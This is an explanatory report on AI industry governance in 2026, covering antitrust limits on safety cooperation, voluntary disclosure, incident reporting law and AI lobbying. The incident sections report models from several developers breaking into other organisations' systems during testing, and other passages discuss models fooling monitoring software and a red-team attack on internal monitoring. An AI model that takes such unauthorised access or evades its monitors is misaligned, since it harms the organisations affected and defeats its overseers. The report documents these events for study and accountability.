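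US guidance leaves the most room for sharing information about threats. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In December 2024 they withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Companies can still describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue, but a favourable answer, called a business review letter, doesn't stop customers from suing.

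### What does the Frontier Model Forum do?

The Frontier Model Forum keeps to activities that carry less risk under competition law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and supports outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in their safeguards, attempts to misuse or break into their systems, and dangerous capabilities.

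Sharing such information helps each member and requires little trust in the others. A company that learns how criminals got past a rival's filters can repair its own the same day. A member that withholds information gains a little, but far less than it would by secretly developing AI faster than an agreement allowed. The Forum has therefore been able to work without inspectors or serious penalties, and its record is weak evidence that the same companies could keep an agreement to slow down.

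### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI) in federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the executives' replies to Amodei and the employees' statement from July. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

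The plaintiffs have a good legal argument but, so far, weak facts. They have to show that the companies made an agreement, and approving of a rival's essay is not agreeing to a limit. None of the executives publicly named a speed or a date. Subscribers would also have to show that they got worse products as a result. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, which is normal for an antitrust case less than three months old.

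Amodei had anticipated the problem in the essay, where he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, added that the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

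Both could be right, because they seem to mean different kinds of talks. Accepting evaluators or comparing safety tests probably needs no waiver. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says Amodei's request covers talks on jointly limiting the pace of development, which are much riskier legally.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower antitrust exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Sharing warnings would help companies respond to an incident, but the proposed exemption wouldn't let them agree to limit the pace of AI development.

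New guidance from regulators would probably be enough to let companies cooperate on safety testing and warnings without an exemption from competition law. An agreement to limit the speed of development would need an act of Congress, because customers could still sue despite the guidance. The act would not protect the companies from competition law abroad. Nobody in Europe could grant such an exemption, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

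### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that Trump administration officials have called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging". The American Conservative makes the same case at length, arguing that only rich, established companies could afford the rules Amodei wants, and that the rules might hold back open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that racing for profit is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

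A slowdown would protect the leading companies more under some rules than others. Fixed costs favour large companies. A $20 million evaluation would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion a year, but 20 percent of the revenue of one that earned $100 million. A limit on how fast developers could advance only the most capable models would favour smaller developers, because they could continue at their current pace and catch up. If every developer had to slow down by the same proportion, the leaders would keep their lead and spend less to defend it.

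The critics are therefore right that the leading companies shouldn't write the limit themselves, but that isn't a good reason to have no limit. A government could set one after hearing from start-ups and customers, exempt models well below the frontier, and pay for evaluations. In his essay, Amodei himself calls regulation the most effective way to pace AI development because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. A limit set by law would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. President Trump has rejected the idea, calling the fear that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax".

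### Developers outside the agreement

A limit that lets smaller developers catch up also lets foreign ones catch up. If the companies in an agreement are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while everyone else continues at full speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and after 18 months it is gone. They could then speed up again or accept that someone else will lead.

In practice the lead might last longer, because developers that copy the leaders' published methods or train on their models' answers would slow down somewhat when the leaders did. But the example shows why an agreement among American companies can gain only limited time unless others join.

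InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to keep China further behind by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies have more time to be careful. That makes it harder to persuade China to take part. Chinese state media described the September plan as an attempt to hold the country back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that *China Daily* wrote that a global framework without China "is not quite global".

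China might still accept limits that protect it as much as they protect the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the easiest agreement to reach. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

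Each side would gain the most by cheating on a speed limit for AI development, which would also be the hardest kind of agreement to verify because the work happens inside private data centres. Neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors into them soon. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but each government would choose what to report.

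## What do AI companies reveal about the risks they create?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to tell the public about the dangers of their models. A well-known argument in economics suggests that competition should push almost every company to disclose what it knows, even when disclosure is voluntary.

### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose ten companies sell similar products whose risk levels run from 1, the safest, to 10. Each company knows its own level and can prove it. Buyers prefer safer products and assume that a silent company has the average risk of all the silent companies.

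If nobody discloses, buyers assume that every product is at level 5.5. Companies at levels 1 to 5 therefore gain by disclosing, and the company at level 1 gains the most. After they disclose, the average among the silent companies rises to 8, so the companies at levels 6 and 7 want to disclose too.

| Companies still silent | Risk that buyers assume | Companies that now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
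| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 to 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 8 | 6 and 7 |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | None |

The last company has no reason to disclose, but buyers can work out its level anyway. If the AI market worked like this, the public wouldn't need a law to find out which developers were the most dangerous.

### Why AI companies can stay silent

The argument assumes that buyers know every company has tested its product. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if buyers don't know this, a company with bad results can withhold them and pass as untested, because companies that really are untested can't prove it.

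The tested companies at risk levels 1 to 6 disclose their results, while the tested companies at levels 7 to 10 and the ten untested companies stay silent. The risk levels of the 14 silent companies total 89 (34 for the tested companies and 55 for the untested ones), so buyers assume each is at about 6.4. This makes the tested company at level 10 look much safer than it is. Even if nine companies in ten had tested, those at levels 9 and 10 would still benefit from staying silent.

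AI developers can often hide the risks they create because some dangers have no agreed test and tests for others give ambiguous results. A law requiring every developer to run the same tests would prevent much of this.

Disclosure can also cost a company more than it earns. In the earlier example of ten companies that have all tested, suppose that looking one level safer is worth $4 million in sales, while publishing the results adds $5 million in expected legal costs. Once only companies 8, 9 and 10 are silent, buyers assume that each is at level 9. Company 8 would gain $4 million by proving its true level but pay $5 million to do so, so it stays silent and no more companies disclose.

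Most importantly for AI, the argument assumes that the buyers are the people in danger. A business choosing a coding model wants to know whether the model will leak its data, but has much less reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a weapon. If buyers won't pay more for a lower risk to other people, even the safest company gains nothing by proving that its risk is low, so buyers can't infer anything from a company's silence. Compulsory testing wouldn't solve this problem unless companies also had to publish the results.

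### What do the companies publish?

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the safeguards they have added and their tests of the model's abilities and dangers. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from its models as a group. Developers publish their safety frameworks too, and some must report incidents to officials or disclose business risks to investors.

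| Document | Who checks it from outside | What the company can leave out | What outsiders learn about models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Evaluators the company invites, if any | Test methods, details of safeguards | Usually nothing, because the card comes with a release |
| Risk report | METR or other reviewers, for some reports | Material it considers sensitive | Something about the most capable ones |
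| Safety framework | Nobody routinely | Measurable limits | The company's rules, but not whether staff follow them |
| Incident report to California | State officials | Incidents below the legal threshold | Little, since the reports are not public |
| Securities filing | Regulators, and investors who sue | Dangers that don't affect investors | Only what could matter to investors |

For years, American developers had no obligation to publish system cards, on time or at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its model card. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that the model wasn't at the frontier. California's frontier AI law, known as SB 53, has covered part of this gap since January 2026. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic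 risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the definition of a frontier model still needs improvement.

Safety frameworks describe what a company intends to do, but outsiders have few ways to check whether it has done it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this is because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and standard external audits are lacking. It also says the frameworks typically have no numerical risk limits, which are common in aviation and nuclear power.

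Risk reports go into more detail, but the company decides which details to publish. One report by Anthropic runs to more than 100 pages and covers how the company monitors its staff's use of Claude. Anthropic redacted one appendix so completely that even the title is missing from the table of contents. Readers who don't know the subject of a redaction can't judge whether it was made for a good reason, such as hiding security measures from thieves.

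Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June, months before its share offering, and the announcement didn't describe any risks. The prospectus it later made public did, but The State of AI, a website about the industry, points out that these warnings exist to tell investors how they might lose money. In the launch example, investors could lose at most the company's $500 billion value, so a prospectus could describe that loss accurately without mentioning the other $9.5 trillion of harm.

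### Models used only inside the company

A company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The model in OpenAI's July incident, for example, was mainly an internal research prototype. In formal models of the AI race, such secrecy makes it easier to cheat on an agreement to slow down.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI models and send the state a summary every quarter. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to publish these assessments. Amendments made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Europe's code of practice asks for a description of how a company uses a model, including in developing other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues,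 2026) found that neither California nor the European Union specifies what information about internal use a company must provide.

Proposed questions for AI companies include how long internal models run without a person steering them, what proportion of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can consistently fool the software that monitors it. The answers would show how far an internal accident might spread before anybody noticed.

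The best argument against publishing the answers is that doing so could intensify the race between companies. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Details of safeguards could also help thieves or a misaligned model get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

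Some evidence supports that compromise. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, which the company could then fix. He needed private access to find them, since a published summary would not have been enough. Publication, however, lets people other than the evaluators compare companies and notice when one stops answering a question.

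### How do the companies score on transparency?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each a kind of information that a company could disclose. The indicators range from a model's training data to its effects on society. Ten cover the model's risks and the measures taken against them, and a few more cover subjects such as incidents and whistleblowers. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and collected the information themselves for six that didn't.

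The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. Anthropic's score fell 5 points from the previous year, Google's 6, OpenAI's 14 and Meta's 29.

The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in transparency. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and added secretive companies such as xAI. Every company in the 2024 edition had prepared its own report, which tends to raise a score, but Anthropic and five others did not in 2025. Some of the decline was real, because several companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. The rise in 2024 was also partly due to a change in method, so the safest conclusion is that transparency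 improved little between 2023 and 2025.

Companies often published the results of their risk tests but seldom described their methods in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without this information, the published scores are hard to interpret, because a model may do well on a test just because its training data included the answers.

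These scores fit the economic theory fairly well. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses were far more open than the rest. They earned about five times as many points on the indicators for data, computing and other resources, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers can demand such information before they sign a contract, unlike people who never buy the product.

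The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI shared no information about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. Less than a year later, the White House chose xAI as one of six companies for the Accord. This suggests that silence about risks does not worry customers and partners enough to make a company open up quickly.

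### What did the companies disclose about the 2026 incidents?

A better test of openness is whether a company reports its own failures. In 2026, models from several developers gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and the companies disclosed these incidents in very different ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the incidents first disclosed | July, with warning signs from May | April onwards | Not disclosed |
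| Company identified them | July 19–20 | July 23–24 | Not disclosed |
| Company notified those affected | Hugging Face by July 21; others over the following months | From July 27 | Not disclosed |
| Public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 | August 5 |
| Organisation named | Yes | No | No |

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible and wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This account was true but very incomplete. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that the decisive alert had come on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. One of OpenAI's teams had also seen models use the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 hadn't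 understood how serious this was.

Outside pressure may have helped produce the fuller account. Three days after the first disclosure, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI had already promised a technical report, which it published on August 26. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research released their own investigation the same day. Few companies publish so much about a failure within six weeks.

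The number of affected organisations also grew. On July 28 OpenAI mentioned a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. It later said it had notified more than 100 organisations by September 26, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The later figure covers a wider range of effects, including disruption to websites, so it doesn't prove that the July statement was misleading. But anyone who relied on the July statement alone would have badly underestimated the problem.

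Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the best evidence that a company will sometimes report a failure it could have hidden. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, and later added a fourth. It said the two affected organisations it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations, but it was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts.

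But Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement, although its earliest dated from April. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have made silence riskier for other companies, as the economic theory predicts. When Anthropic announced its own incidents, it also argued that they were less worrying than OpenAI's because they were due more to badly configured tests than to its models' values. Its case was fair, but a company that investigates itself can choose which facts to report and how to explain them.

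Meta disclosed the least. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed its incident one day after launching a coding product, and after The Information, a technology news site, had reported the incident. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) notes that Meta did not give the date of the test or name the model or the organisation affected. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta delayed its disclosure until after the launch. Google has since acknowledged an incident too.

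*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) analyses 18 incidents from the year and warns that its sample includes only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. These cases therefore can't show which company has the safest models. A company that rarely checks its tests and discloses little could easily look safer than one that checks them all.

The public AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). More harm, wider use or better reporting could explain the increase. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to any visible response.

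### What must a company report by law?

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. The law also didn't cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents, or a separate incident in May in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the May incident before Reuters linked it to the company, Mission Local reports.

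Legislators created the gap through late amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. In the final version, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company therefore has no duty under that category to report a near miss, although near misses are the least harmful way to learn about a danger. Laws on data breaches don't fill the gap, because they generally put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

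OpenAI now wants California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help only if companies also had to report what they found. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, likewise concludes that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws. New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to SB 53.

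The public will learn little even from the reports that companies do file. From 2027, California will publish an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names. The state also has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critical paper from the advocacy group ARI. ARI expects enforcement to depend on journalists, the attorney general's suspicions and employees who speak up.

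### Can employees speak up?

Some employees have had a strong financial reason not to speak publicly about risks. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them.

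An agreement that lets a company take away employees' shares if they criticise it can keep them quiet even if the company never enforces it. An employee who holds $2 million in shares and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing them by speaking out faces an expected loss of $200,000, while the benefit goes almost entirely to other people. Outsiders can't tell how many employees have kept quiet for this reason.

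SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments removed contractors from the law's special protection and limited it to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a dangerous result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

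Much of what worries AI researchers is legal, which seriously limits the protection they get from whistleblower laws. Federal law protects employees of public companies who report that the company is deceiving its shareholders. It doesn't clearly protect an employee who believes the company has told shareholders the truth but is still endangering everyone else.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger or hide it?

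Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their models to make the models seem powerful. Others accuse the same companies of hiding the dangers. A company that exaggerated would favour dramatic warnings that advertised its technology, and outsiders who examined its claims would find less danger than it had described. A company that hid dangers would be vague about its own failures, and outsiders would find more danger than it had disclosed.

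Some evidence supports the publicity theory. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", a warning that could also serve as a sales pitch. Anthropic told the public that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. That figure is useful evidence about the pace of AI research, but it can also help sell software.

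Publicity can't explain the less flattering disclosures, though, because companies wouldn't choose such details to impress customers. Anthropic reported that its models had got into other organisations' systems by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, without finding any complex flaws. OpenAI admitted that it had missed early warnings and said it had delayed major training runs.

The evidence that companies hide information is stronger for particular failures. Meta confirmed its incident only after a journalist found it, and the press also revealed OpenAI's involvement in the German case. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for playing down automated research without enough support. Playing down a risk is the opposite of what the publicity theory predicts, though METR didn't show that the risk was high.

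An AI company can warn about the risks of AI in general and still hide its own models' failures, because admitting that a particular model failed a test would harm the company much more than a general warning. The admission could lose sales, invite lawsuits or delay a release. Outsiders need the details of these failures to judge whether the company's safeguards work.

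## How do AI companies influence lawmakers, and what does their money achieve?

Lawmakers learn much of what they know about frontier AI from the companies that build it. The companies employ many of the people who understand the technology, so they would have influence even if they spent nothing on politics. In 2026 the companies, their executives and their investors also spent heavily on lobbying and elections.

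The worry is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how capture might happen in American AI policy. The experts mentioned six channels most often.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
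| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and make their case to officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or steer what they study | 10 |
| Information management | Control what officials and the public find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from officials' deference to prestigious firms | 7 |
| Media capture | Shape news coverage | 7 |

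The numbers reflect which channels the experts thought of, and those may not be the ones that work best. Election spending isn't on the list, probably because AI companies did little of it before 2025.

### Free help for friendly legislators

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly give free help to legislators who already agree with them, rather than changing legislators' minds or trading money for votes. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours to spare for an AI bill that needs 100. If a company supplies the other 60 by providing analysis, draft text and information about how other members are likely to vote, the office can finish the bill. An opponent of the bill has no use for that help. Lobbying can therefore change what Congress does without changing anyone's opinion, by affecting which legislators have the resources to act.

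This help can improve a law, since a developer's engineers know which safety tests are practical. But the company decides whom to help and which facts to include, and the offices with the fewest staff need the help most. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found that state legislators with less staff support and experience relied more on ready-made bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of companies and conservative legislators. This matters for AI because American states have passed more AI rules than Congress has.

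Companies also hire former officials. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for their connection to the senator. People also move from industry into government. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* points out that David Sacks, a technology investor whom President Trump put in charge of challenging state AI laws, still held stakes, with his firm, in more than 400 AI-related companies.

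Trade groups let companies share the cost of lobbying and oppose a bill without putting their own names to it. One of them, the Data Center Coalition, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*.

Funding for research and nonprofits can make a company's view look more widely shared than it is. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) compared corporate foundations' grants with public comments on proposed federal rules in *Hall of Mirrors*. After receiving a grant, a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the donor company, and in similar terms. The nonprofits may have been sincere, because companies tend to fund people who already agree with them. But an official who reads both comments may think two independent groups reached the same conclusion. AI developers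 fund a good deal of safety research, so officials have reason to ask who paid for it even when the work is sound.

Finally, companies appeal to the public through advertising and their executives' essays. If voters accept a company's description of the problem, legislators will probably use it as their starting point.

### How much do they spend on lobbying?

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, except for Anthropic's, which comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD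 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The second-quarter figures for Google and Microsoft come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

| Company | 2025 | Latest quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 5.9 (third) |
| Alphabet | 16.6 | 3.6 (second, Google) |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.7 (second) |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 2.2 (third) |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.1 (third) |
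| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.5 (third) |

Anthropic and OpenAI are increasing their lobbying spending fastest. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.8 million, each more than it spent in all of 2025. Meta still spent far more than the two combined.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, but the figures in their own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes directly from the filings.

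Only part of this money goes toward lobbying about the dangers of AI. In the third quarter, Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, chip exports and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's topics included copyright as well as safety oversight and cybersecurity tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Companies don't have to break down their spending by topic, so outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's $26.3 million went on AI. They list the bills they discussed but don't have to say which side they took.

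The filings also leave out a lot of work that influences policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that pays a large lobbying firm for advice on its messaging. The firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither has to disclose the fee. Public relations, research grants and lobbying of state governments don't appear in the federal totals either.

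A chief executive's friendship with the president may influence policy more than the lobbying a company discloses. Nvidia's Jensen Huang spent months pressing Trump to allow sales of its H200 chips to China, and in December 2025 the administration agreed, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia's lobbying spending grew nearly eightfold that year but was still only $5 million. Trump may have had his own reasons to agree, and the decision may not last, because House leaders of both parties now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

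### Two networks with opposite aims

AI industry money goes mainly through two networks of super PACs. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state laws. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic.

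Both networks use the same structure, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks the spending. A lead committee passes money to one committee that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. Each network also has a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, which makes the money hard to trace.

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). The company stipulated that the nonprofit couldn't spend its money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). That condition is weaker than it seems, because a gift that covers the nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to the committee that backs Democrats (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*).

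### Why the winning candidates prove little

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85 percent) won, according to NDTV Profit, which reported while two of the races were still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed (59 percent) won.

But many of its candidates were in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50 percent chance should expect 42 winners (38 + 4) even if its money has no effect. A group that backs 17 candidates in even races and raises each one's chance from 50 to 60 percent should expect only about 10 winners, but one or two of them would have lost without its help.

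Sledge's analysis of election records, published five days before the vote, found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the biggest late exception, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). It was a very good year for Democrats, so her defeat is also weak evidence of what AI money achieves.

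The networks had good reason to concentrate on primaries. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in general elections changed almost nobody's choice of candidate. Persuasion seemed easier in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. A primary in a safe seat also usually decides who goes to Congress.

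A candidate may not vote as a group hopes, even if they owe it their seat. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of the kind of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First had also run ads for him. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails".

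The groups also can't easily claim that voters endorsed their policies, because most of their ads don't discuss AI. For example, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Leading the Future committee spent about $372,000 on an ad that called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI.

### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him, depending on the count, and other committees brought AI-focused groups' total support for him to nearly $19 million.

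Bores narrowly lost, so the side that spent less got the result it wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry spent $8 million without replacing a supporter of regulation with an opponent.

Leading the Future's attack ads may even have helped Bores. He was polling in single digits before the group got involved, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin's organization campaigns for AI regulation, so he had a reason to present the result this way, and Bores might have risen anyway as voters got to know him.

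The networks may have aimed the money at other politicians. Molly White, the researcher who runs Citation Needed, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that the networks want to warn candidates who are thinking of taking a position on AI. The cryptocurrency industry used this strategy in 2024. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* describes the strategy as using money to discipline lawmakers. If it works, its main effect is to stop lawmakers from introducing bills, which can't be measured by counting the candidates who won.

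There is little sign that AI money in politics worked in 2026. A Utah legislator who had attacked AI super PACs by name won a state Senate seat. After the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

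### Meta's committees and the different totals

Meta runs its own political committees, which concentrate on state elections and were prepared to spend $65 million on candidates in states including California, Illinois and Texas. Meta also joined Google in creating a $10 million committee for California legislative races. This spending makes sense for a company that wants to avoid state AI laws, because a state legislative race costs much less than one for Congress. Most reports on the midterms leave it out because they cover only federal races.

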